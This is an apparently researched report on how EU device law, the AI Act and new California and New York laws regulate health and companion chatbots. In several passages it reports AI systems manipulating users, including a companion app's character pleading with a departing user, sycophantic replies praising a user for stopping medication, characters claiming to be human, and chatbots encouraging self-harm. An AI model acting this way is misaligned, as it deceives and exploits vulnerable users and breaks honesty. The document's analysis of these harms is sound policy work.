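- A tip of the day that everyone receives carries a low likelihood of falling under the MDR.
- A tip that responds to the conversation, such as packing medicines in separate bags after the user mentions a trip, carries a low to moderate one.
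- A seasonal warning about infections carries a moderate one, especially if the timing matches a stage of treatment.
- Advice based on the user's known illness, or on a prediction about her health needs, carries a high one.

One of the study's examples supports caution about the last group. In it, the chatbot reminds someone with high blood pressure to take anticoagulants, but doctors use other drugs to lower blood pressure. Another example seems too strict. The high group includes a message that a prescription may be running low, although the researchers accept that an ordinary phone alarm can remind people to take their tablets without being a device.

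### Hospital or app store

A chatbot that tells the general public that a daily walk can improve well-being would typically fall outside the MDR. If a hospital introduces the same chatbot at discharge as part of follow-up care, the researchers advise assuming that it is a device, even if it gives only general information. If its functions are low-risk, such as education or administration, it may still be in class I.

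Selling a product through an app store does not exempt it from device law if it has a medical purpose. Osborne Clarke's *EU confirms app stores and developers are subject to medical device laws* (2025) reports that guidance from June 2025 sets out the responsibilities of app platforms that carry such software. Without medical claims, however, the downloaded version may fall outside device law.

### Questions about suicide

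Hospitals often monitor recovery with standard questionnaires, some of which ask about thoughts of suicide. When patients returned the forms by post, nobody expected an immediate response. A chatbot can respond at once, so ignoring a patient who reports such thoughts looks more like neglect.

The chatbot's class depends partly on how its maker designs it to respond to suicide risk. Stroke survivors have a raised risk of suicide, so the researchers think leaving out questions that could reveal it might amount to negligence. A standard message with a helpline number generally doesn't make the chatbot a device. Automatic alerts to a clinician would probably put it in class IIb, and a chatbot that counsels people in a crisis by itself could be in class III.

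A company that wants to stay outside the MDR therefore has a reason to offer only the helpline number. An alert would be better for some patients, but it can deter people from being honest if they fear someone will intervene against their will. The researchers suggest asking for consent before sending an alert.

### Why tone rarely counts

Suppose two versions of the coach recommend the same exercises, but one is dry and the other is affectionate and says it missed the user. Regulators would normally treat them alike under the MDR, because they look mainly at what a chatbot is for. Its tone matters only if it suggests that the chatbot has medical authority.

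A chatbot's tone contributes a lot to dependence and sycophancy. If a user writes that she has stopped taking her tablets because she feels fine, a chatbot designed to please might praise her for listening to her body. The maker of a medical device must identify and reduce foreseeable risks like this one, but device regulators won't check for them in a well-being app. A flattering personality doesn't make a chatbot a device, but it can count as a hazard if the chatbot is one.

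Both versions are subject to the AI Act's ban on some harmful forms of manipulation. The researchers contrast offering a patient a shorter session on a tired day with telling them that skipping exercises means "failing your family".

### Prof. Valmed, a certified chatbot

A chatbot that uses a language model can be certified under the MDR. VDE (2025), a German technology association that had worked with the maker, announced in April 2025 that a notified body had certified the chatbot Prof. Valmed in class IIb. It helps medical professionals make decisions about diagnosis and treatment. It uses a language model to search a database of validated medical sources and answers with references, according to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*.

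The technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The software finds relevant passages in approved documents and bases its answer on them, so an assessor can trace the answer to its source. Freely generated answers cannot be traced this way, and Marsfeldt and colleagues knew of no purely generative chatbot with a certificate.

Prof. Valmed is a limited precedent for the stroke chatbot because a doctor can open a reference and notice that it doesn't fit the patient, whereas a stroke survivor with aphasia may struggle to read it. The next certified product was also for clinical staff. Tandem Health's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* describes its medical records tool as the second product based on a large language model to get a class II certificate.

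### From device class to high-risk AI

An AI chatbot in class IIa or above is also a high-risk system under the AI Act. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), sets two conditions for this status. The AI must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and it must require assessment by a notified body. An ordinary class I chatbot does not meet the second condition, and neither does a device that a hospital makes for its own use. A chatbot that follows only fixed if-then rules is not AI under the Act.

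The 2026 amendments kept the link. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) records the industry's disappointment that medical devices did not get the exemption that industrial AI won. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved only machinery out of the main high-risk regime. It also postponed the high-risk duties for devices until 2 August 2028 and told the Commission to specify by August 2027 which of these duties it can limit because device law already gives equal protection. A product already on the market before the Act's cut-off date can stay there without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly, which may happen soon for a chatbot.

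Another reform could still remove most of the effect. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the device regulations to a different section of the AI Act's annex (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *Medical device AI in limbo* (2026) explains that devices would keep the high-risk label but their makers would have almost no duties under the Act. The law firm welcomes this, arguing that devices should never have been in the Act. Legislators disagreed in the 2026 amendments, writing that the Act complements product law by addressing risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour.

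The Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on the reform (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*), and the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos*, 2026). The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. These organisations earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable for chatbots because their behaviour is harder to predict than that of most devices.

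### What EU device law requires

The table assumes a chatbot in class IIa or above and leaves out the high-risk duties that have yet to apply.

| Duty | Does EU device law supply it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Honesty about being an AI and about competence | Mostly. Makers must describe the purpose and limits truthfully, and the AI Act separately requires disclosure that the user is talking to an AI. |
| 2. No manipulation or cultivated dependence | Partly. Makers must control foreseeable risks, but no device rule addresses engagement features. |
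| 3. Testing before release | Yes, with outside review. In class I the maker certifies itself. |
| 4. Monitoring and incident reports | Yes. Makers must monitor the device and report serious incidents. |
| 5. Change control | Yes. Substantial changes typically need a new review. |
| 6. Crisis response | Partly. Makers must address foreseeable disclosures of self-harm, but the response can be a helpline number. |
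| 7. Liability and remedy | Partly. Compensation comes mainly from product-liability law. |
| 8. Continuity and access | Partly. Makers must give authorities and the hospitals they supply six months' notice if ending supply could seriously harm patients. |

### Whether to become a device

Marsfeldt and colleagues doubt that every maker of a health chatbot should seek device status. A certificate lets a maker offer features that support treatment, and it can make hospitals more willing to adopt the product, which brings in the patients it is meant for. But the maker must pay for clinical evidence and outside review, and it can change the product less freely. The study does not estimate these burdens, so a small company cannot use it to judge whether certification is worthwhile.

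The researchers suggest two intermediate routes. A maker can start with class I functions and add riskier ones later, or put the medical function in a separate certified module and leave the rest of the chatbot outside the MDR. They warn that regulators may assess the whole product if the maker closely integrates the parts or markets them as one. A chatbot is hard to divide this way because its users mix medical and other subjects.

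Keeping a tool outside EU device law is sensible if it only reminds people to take their tablets, but harder to justify if it also discusses whether they should stop taking them.

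## Companion apps under the EU AI Act

Most companion apps make no medical claims, so medical device law does not cover them. The EU's AI Act still applies, because it covers AI systems that companies offer in the EU, whatever their purpose. It bans a few practices, sets detailed duties for high-risk systems and, for most other chatbots, mainly requires that users be told they are talking to an AI. Separate rules apply to the general-purpose models that many apps run on.

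Suppose a small company offers Juno, an app that plays an affectionate friend. Juno remembers what users tell it and talks with them by voice. A €10 monthly subscription adds longer calls and better memory. The company rents its language model from a larger developer.

| Part of the Act | Does it cover Juno? | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulation and exploitation (Article 5) | Only if a feature distorts users' decisions and is likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
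| High-risk duties (Article 6 and Annex III) | Only if Juno infers emotions from users' voices or other biometric data | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Duty to tell users they are talking to an AI (Article 50) | Yes | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Rules for general-purpose models (Articles 51 to 55) | No, they bind the developer of the model | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

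The percentages refer to worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small one, such as Juno's maker. If Juno's maker had an annual turnover of €4 million, a regulator could fine it at most €120,000 for hiding that Juno is an AI and €280,000 for banned manipulation.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU published the regulation on 24 July 2026, nine days before those duties were due to begin. The European Parliament and Council said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duty to tell users that they are interacting with an AI took effect on 2 August as planned.

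### Inside five companion apps

In November 2025 Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, a team based mainly at Trinity College Dublin, examined five real apps that resemble Juno: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky (*Playing Games with My Heart*, 2026). They started from a list of more than 130 apps and chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let people customise their character.

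Following the same script on each app, one researcher created an account and a character, explored the free features, bought virtual currency and a subscription, and then cancelled. The researcher also left each app unused for periods of 4 and 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. Two team members separately annotated recordings of the later stages and compared their notes.

They looked for dark patterns, which are interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. A typical example is a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" for declining. They also recorded human-like design, such as a character that claims to have emotions or suggests going out for coffee.

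| App | Missing or misleading information | Slanted or restricted choices | Human-like design | Stereotypes and sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 | 3 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 | 33 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 | 4 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 | 13 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 | 2 |

The team found another 89 dark patterns that fitted neither of the first two columns. Many of the designs used the user's relationship with the character to sell something. Paradot told users that the character was forming memories, then asked them to upgrade when they tried to read those memories. Replika placed the character in the background of its subscription screens. Replika, Linky and Paradot also gave the relationship a level that rose with use and unlocked features such as more "intimacy".

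The researcher then told each character they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character answered, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the researcher deeply. HiWaifu's character was slightly reproachful but walked away, and Paradot's character sent only a picture of a blank face.

These numbers describe what the apps contain, not how they affect people. The researchers used a male account that asked for a female companion, and they saw only what a new user would see. They disagreed on 12% of the 89 unusual patterns, often over whether ordinary marketing had become manipulation. Many mobile games also offer daily rewards and virtual currencies, though they rarely use messages begging players to stay. The researchers didn't compare the apps with mobile games, so the study can't show that companion apps are worse.

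### Manipulation and vulnerability

Article 5 bans manipulation only when three conditions are met. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

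A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It too applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Suppose a user called Anna tells Juno she is leaving, Juno pleads with her, and she pays €10 for another month. The plea may be manipulative and may have changed her decision, but losing €10 is not significant harm. Her case would be stronger if similar pleas had led her to spend her savings or give up her friends. It would also be stronger if she were 13, because the Act lists age as a vulnerability. The Act doesn't list loneliness, although an isolated person's social situation might qualify.

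Juno is therefore probably legal as a product, but one of its features could still break the ban. Rauh and colleagues likewise leave open whether the dark patterns they found amount to prohibited manipulation. The word "purposefully" could be hard to apply in court, because a model may learn to plead from users' high ratings of pleading replies, without anyone at the company having planned it.

Regulation 2026/1744 also added two bans on AI-generated images and similar material. One covers intimate material showing identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), both apply from 2 December 2026. They matter to companion apps because many generate pictures. The first ban still allows erotic images of an invented adult companion. But if users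 could foreseeably upload a colleague's photograph to generate nude images of the companion in her likeness, the provider would need reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

### The high-risk list and the user's voice

Apart from products such as medical devices, a system is high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
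- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

Companionship is not one of them, so a companion that only exchanges text is normally not high-risk, however intimate the conversation.

Juno's voice feature could change that, because the biometrics area includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Inferring from Anna's trembling voice that she is sad probably meets this definition, while responding to a typed message saying she is miserable does not.

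SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's overview of the Commission's draft guidelines, classes emotion recognition as high-risk but excludes purely physical states such as pain or fatigue. Juno could then detect that Anna sounds tired without being high-risk, but not that she sounds sad, even though a sigh can signal either.

The company could avoid the problem by converting speech to text and discarding the tone. A newer kind of model processes the sound directly and may answer a crying user more softly without labelling her as sad. Its provider could argue that recognising emotions is not the system's purpose, but that argument is weaker if the company advertises a companion that can hear how its users feel.

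The guidelines that should settle such cases are not final. The European Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended the consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year.

If Juno is high-risk, its maker will have to manage risks, keep technical records and logs, arrange human oversight and assess the system before release. After release, the maker will have to monitor the app and report serious incidents. These duties begin in December 2027. Since August 2026, companies that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it.

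Oddly, this means that a text companion that pleads with users who try to leave stays in the lighter tier, while a voice companion that speaks more gently when it detects crying may be high-risk.

### Telling users that Juno is an AI

Article 50 requires providers to design a chatbot so that people know by the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person.

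The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) reserve the exception for cases in which an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are interacting with AI. A provider cannot rely on it if the system is open to the general public, including people to whom this is less obvious, such as children. Juno therefore needs a notice.

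Two of the Commission's examples come close to companionship. In one, a character in a single-player video game needs no notice if it is clear to every player, including vulnerable ones, that nobody else can be taking part. Covington's summary of the earlier draft mentions game characters without the single-player condition. The condition makes sense because a stranger in an online game might be a person.

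A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal and imitates its behaviour needs a notice. Most owners will realise it is a robot when they first charge it, but someone with dementia might not. Linky has an even weaker case for the exception. The Dublin study found that it lets users chat with other people as well as AI characters and doesn't clearly separate notifications from the two.

One prominent notice is enough for most chatbots, but the guidelines state that periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for AI companions, because users may become attached to or dependent on them. The guidelines do not set an interval for these reminders. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks or seems confused about it, so a character that insists it is human, as Garcia alleged some on Character.AI did, would break the rule. A sentence in the terms of service or a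 vague label such as "assistant" is not sufficient disclosure.

Juno's maker must also put machine-readable marks on the speech, pictures and text that the app generates. Regulation 2026/1744 gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.

These guidelines are final but do not bind the courts. The European Commission (2026) approved their content in July but left formal adoption until the translations were ready. By 5 November, its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered the translations and described the guidelines as adopted.

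A national authority will normally enforce these duties because Juno runs on another company's model. The EU's AI Office supervises most chatbots whose provider also developed the model. Anyone may complain to the responsible authority.

### A user who already knows

A single notice can correct a false belief about who is speaking. This is valuable to a child, a new user, or anyone who receives a flirtatious message from a stranger on Linky. It also helps people judge what a character tells them. Someone who knows Juno is software has a reason to doubt its story about a trip to the seaside.

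But many users don't hold this false belief. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who began a post by acknowledging that the companion was a program. The user had still grown attached to it, worried about what would happen to "her" if the conversations stopped, and had not talked to her for about a day since the worry began. This user would have learned nothing new from another notice.

People can have feelings about something they know is artificial, as when they cry at films. Feelings for a companion app grow because it remembers the user, answers at once and seems to care. Rauh and colleagues therefore doubt that a one-off warning is enough for apps whose business depends on frequent, intimate contact.

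Periodic reminders may do a little more, mainly by interrupting long sessions and giving users a chance to stop. But people learn to ignore messages they see often, as the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines.

Anna might benefit more from facts she doesn't already know. Article 50 does not require the company to tell her, for example, that Juno's pleas tend to keep people subscribed, or that an update next month may change its personality.

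Changing the companion's behaviour would probably help most. Knox and colleagues point to the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s. Neglected Tamagotchis died, which distressed the children who had them, but some that were well cared for grew up, found a partner and left. A companion could similarly make it easy for a user to say goodbye.

### The model underneath

The developer of Juno's language model must document the model, give companies such as Juno's maker the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

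Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk. A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate other models. The developer must evaluate the model, test it with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Rauh and colleagues suggest that the models behind companion apps might qualify as posing systemic risk because of the known risk of harm, including death. This seems doubtful for a small model. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to large-scale effects, so a weak model that gives one person terrible advice would not meet the definition. If Juno runs on a leading developer's model, that model probably already has systemic-risk status for reasons unrelated to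 companionship.

The developer's tests might show how readily the model manipulates people in general, but not how it behaves with Juno's persona, memory and sales prompts.

### What the AI Act requires

The table compares a companion app in the lighter tier with one that is high-risk, once the postponed duties apply.

| Duty | In the lighter tier | If high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Honesty about being an AI and about competence | Partly. The provider must disclose the AI but need not explain its limits. | Mostly. The provider must also document capabilities and limits. |
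| 2. No manipulation or cultivated dependence | Partly. The ban depends on significant harm. | Partly. The provider must also manage foreseeable risks to health. |
| 3. Testing before release | No. | Yes, though in most areas the provider assesses itself. |
| 4. Monitoring and incident reports | No. | Yes. |
| 5. Change control | No. | Yes. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. |
| 6. Crisis response | No. | Partly. The provider may need a protocol to control a known risk. |
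| 7. Liability and remedy | Partly. Regulators can order changes, but compensation comes from other laws. | Partly, for the same reason. |
| 8. Continuity and access | No, except that notices must meet accessibility rules. | Partly. The system must meet accessibility rules, but the provider may close it. |

### Should companionship be high-risk?

Rauh and colleagues want AI services with significant potential to form relationships to count as high-risk. Providers of these services would then have to meet most of the requirements that the lighter tier lacks, especially testing and incident reporting.

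They propose updating Annex III under the criteria in Article 7. One criterion, the vulnerability of the people affected, supports their case. However, Article 7 lets the Commission add new uses only within the eight existing areas. Unless the Commission could fit companionship into one of these, Parliament and the Council would have to change the law. They have just delayed the high-risk duties, partly because compliance was proving more burdensome than they had expected.

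*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* gives the proposal some support. Knox and colleagues list high attachment anxiety as a harmful trait, and Nomi's plea looks like an example. They judge harm by comparing users' lives with what they would be without the companion, and with what they would be with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison favours rules that improve the product over rules that drive it off the market. But their claims are still untested, and they accept that companions may improve some people's well-being and relationships.

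Their definition of a companion covers any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. If the high-risk list used a similar test, it would probably include ChatGPT and Claude, and it could put a homework helper in the same category as Replika.

There are other reasons to keep the lighter tier. The high-risk duties suit systems that make decisions about people, such as software that screens job applicants. Human oversight is harder to arrange for a companion, because employees might have to read intimate conversations. The paperwork would also burden a small company more than a large one. Existing laws already cover many of the practices, as Rauh and colleagues acknowledge, citing the €5 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed over Replika.

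These objections apply more strongly to listing every chatbot that someone might befriend than to making companion apps test their products and report serious incidents. The evidence of harm is thin partly because nobody has to collect it. An app with a million users in the EU does not have to count how often its characters encourage self-harm. Listing only services designed or marketed for lasting emotional relationships would produce some of that evidence, although it would miss the many people who confide in general-purpose assistants.

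### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission is also trying to restrict addictive design through consumer law, which applies whether or not an AI system is high-risk. It published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would turn the existing directive on unfair commercial practices into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty obligations on digital fairness.

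The proposed Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a recent proposal to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The Digital Fairness Act would give users an off switch for addictive features and ban loot boxes (purchases with random contents) for minors (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would also ban dark patterns and require clearer prices for purchases with virtual currency (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*, 2026). Fines for cross-border abuses could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

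Several of these rules address practices the Dublin team found. All five apps used virtual currencies, and Linky sold random draws of cards. The final law could also help someone like Anna, whom Article 5 probably does not protect, if it lets users switch off addictive features without having to prove significant harm.

Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the text may change. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes many of its ideas but questions its scope and coherence. For companion apps, the off switch may be the hardest part to define. A provider can easily let users turn off daily rewards, relationship levels and notifications. It is less clear what the provider should turn off when users keep coming back for the character's affection, which is also what they are paying for.

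## Companion chatbots as a category of their own in California and New York

California and New York have each made companion chatbots a separate legal category, whereas the EU regulates them under a law that covers every kind of AI system. New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both mainly require crisis referrals and reminders that the companion is not human. In autumn 2026 both states enacted stricter laws to protect minors, which also restrict how a chatbot may talk.

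### Three laws compared

New York's first law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, was part of the 2025 state budget. Governor Kathy Hochul said it responded to people, especially teenagers, using chatbots for emotional support (WSHU (2025)). California's SB 243 came next, followed by New York's second law, S9051B, which adds a separate Article 48 and leaves Article 47 in force.

| | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 | New York, S9051B |
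|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters | AI that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship | Generative AI that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses |
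| Exemptions | Customer service, internal business use, and tools primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help | Bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical help; video-game characters that keep to the game; simple voice assistants | Internal business use, and customer-service, efficiency, research or technical bots that cannot discuss anything else |
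| Duties | A crisis protocol, and a notice that the companion is not human, daily and every three hours in long chats | A crisis protocol, a notice if users could be misled, a warning about suitability for minors, extra duties towards known minors, and annual reports | No "unsafe" features for minors or for users whose age the provider has not checked |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Injured people | Attorney general |
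| Penalties | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus court orders and legal fees | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages, restitution, surrender of profits and court orders |
| In force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026, with reports from July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Under Article 47, a provider must direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Penalties go to a suicide-prevention fund, according to *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (Gonzalez, 2025).

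SB 243 also requires providers to have a crisis protocol for users of all ages and to publish its details. If a provider knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the companion is an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. A company can therefore avoid these three duties by not learning its users' ages.

S9051B removes that advantage. A provider may offer the restricted features only if it does not know the user to be a minor and has used an approved method to check. It can't just accept a user's claim to be an adult. It must offer more than one method, at least one of which must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the provider. It must delete the information it collects for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires keeping it.

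*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) describes the law as requiring companies to verify users' ages. An adult who declines to be checked will get the same version as a child. A company could avoid checking ages by removing the restricted features for everyone.

Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), gives a start date of 1 January 2027, as does LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that one news report gave 1 June instead, and that the Senate's page lists an approval memo. New York governors sometimes use such memos to record amendments that legislators have agreed to pass later, so the date could still change.

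### Four products under the three definitions

The definitions produce different results for four familiar products.

| Product | Article 47 | SB 243 | S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance app | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| General-purpose assistant with memory | Doubtful | Probably covered | Covered on a plain reading |
| AI character in a video game | Covered if it simulates a lasting relationship | Exempt if it keeps to the game | Covered |
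| Customer-service bot | Exempt | Exempt if used only for that purpose | Exempt only if it cannot discuss other topics |

The romance app clearly meets all three parts of Article 47's definition because it remembers the user, asks how he is feeling and talks about his private life. It also meets California's broader test of what a chatbot can do.

A general-purpose assistant that remembers a user's job and discusses her marriage could still fall outside Article 47's category if it never asks an unprompted question about her feelings. Its provider could also argue that it designed and marketed the assistant primarily for research and efficiency. California's exemption is harder to use because people do not use ChatGPT only for productivity. S9051B's exemption is even harder to use because an assistant that can answer questions on any subject can't meet the single-topic condition. No court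 or regulator has yet ruled on this reading.

S9051B has no exemption for video games, and it prohibits output suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or feels human emotions. A game's provider would therefore have to check a player's age before letting a language model play a knight who admits to being afraid of a dragon. The law covers only generative AI, so a knight with a fixed script could say the same line to anyone.

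A furniture shop's customer-service bot that handles deliveries but will also write a poem on request would fail the single-topic condition and lose the exemption. A reply such as "I'm so sorry your sofa is late" might then suggest human emotion. The shop could avoid this by restricting the bot to furniture, which would do its customers little harm, but a small shop that rents the bot from another company might find that difficult.

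### The twelve restricted features

S9051B lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features". Most of them concern the model's behaviour, although the law calls them design features.

| What the chatbot may not do | What the rule governs |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is human, alive or feels human emotions | Model behaviour |
| State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them | Model behaviour |
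| Present output as its personal opinion or make emotional appeals | Model behaviour |
| Engage in flattery or sycophancy | Model behaviour |
| Raise the user's emotions without being asked | Model behaviour |
| Use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago | Memory |
| Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | Model behaviour |
| Simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies | Future regulations |
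| Endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | Model behaviour |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults | Model behaviour |
| Put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails | Model behaviour and the provider's goals |
| Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Model behaviour |

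The sycophancy rule is an unusually direct attempt to require alignment by law. To comply, a provider must train, instruct or filter its model so that it stops flattering young users; adding a notice to the screen is not enough.

The law does not define flattery or sycophancy, however. A chatbot can probably say "well done" after a correct answer, but it is less clear how it may respond when a 13-year-old shares a bad poem. Calling the poem brilliant would be flattery, but a decent teacher might also praise a single good line before suggesting changes. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which leaves it unclear where ordinary responsiveness becomes illegal (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

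The rule on opinions has a similar weakness, because it may change a model's phrasing more than its influence. If a pupil asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, "I prefer the second" sounds like a personal opinion and "The second is clearer because it names the problem" probably does not, but both give the pupil much the same advice. The rule on professional relationships could also affect a study app that introduces itself as the pupil's maths tutor.

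The memory rule is the most worrying for safety. If a girl told an assistant on Monday that she has a nut allergy and asked for a biscuit recipe on Wednesday, the assistant could not take the allergy into account. The rule also makes no exception for warning signs, such as the earlier disclosures of suicidal thoughts in *Garcia*. New York's attorney general could perhaps interpret the rule to allow such uses, but legislators could fix it more reliably by adding an exception.

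### How the New York bill changed

The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". Legislators dropped that rule and also removed a prohibition on output that facilitates serious physical harm to others. The second removal is surprising given the current lawsuits over violence.

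Its flattery rule applied only when a chatbot put flattery ahead of the user's safety. The final version prohibits flattery altogether.

The final law has weaker enforcement than the original bill because it has no provision for private lawsuits. The original bill would have let injured people sue for punitive damages as well as compensation. If a chatbot encouraged a user to harm himself and he did so, courts would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the harm unless the company proved otherwise. That presumption would have made causation, a major obstacle for the families suing OpenAI, much easier to prove.

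The attorney general must instead run a website for complaints, and can ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. Losing a model could cost a large company far more than a $25,000 penalty. Even so, a single office will have to choose which conversations to investigate from a huge number.

### California's Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026).

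Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because he thought it could effectively ban children from using companion chatbots. In his veto message, which a California Legislature analysis reproduces, he promised to develop a new bill that built on SB 243.

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. From July 2027, a provider that admits children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified companion, and must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The assessment must describe how the provider tested for harm and, if the provider used only public benchmarks, justify the lack of other tests. Independent auditors will check compliance.

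This is a form of change control, which chatbot statutes have generally lacked. A substantial modification is an update that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. If a new model made a companion much more flattering, the provider would probably have to reassess the companion before children used it. But an update can alter a companion's personality without obviously changing its performance, and the provider is the first to judge whether the change is material.

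The law's behavioural rules resemble New York's but leave more room for judgement. A provider must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion;
- expressing romantic interest in a child;
- discouraging breaks or telling the child to return often;
- asking for purchases to maintain the relationship;
- encouraging reliance on it for emotional support;
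- giving excessive praise that is out of proportion to the context.

The last of these would let the chatbot encourage a young poet without calling her a genius. The "reasonable measures" standard also suits language models better than an absolute ban, because no provider can guarantee what a model will write. New York's law applies to features that produce prohibited output "at any point" in an interaction. A provider might argue that a single prohibited sentence is an accident and not a feature, but no court has yet decided the question.

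By default, a child will be limited to one hour of use at a time and two hours a day. The provider must also turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations, and only a parent can change these settings. Unlike New York, California allows the chatbot to use information needed to keep the child safe.

If the provider finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It may not notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, an exception that matters for a teenager in despair about what happens at home.

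Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, but the main replacement duties begin in July. Unless the deletion is also delayed, children could lose the three-hourly reminders for six months before they get the stronger protections.

### Lobbying over definitions and exemptions

One exemption in a definition can free a product from every duty in a law, so companies have good reason to care about definitions. According to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), the technology industry has contributed heavily to many state chatbot bills, some of which became law in 2026 with wording that exempts most popular chatbots. NPR reports that bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely follow SB 243, which consumer advocates consider friendly to industry.

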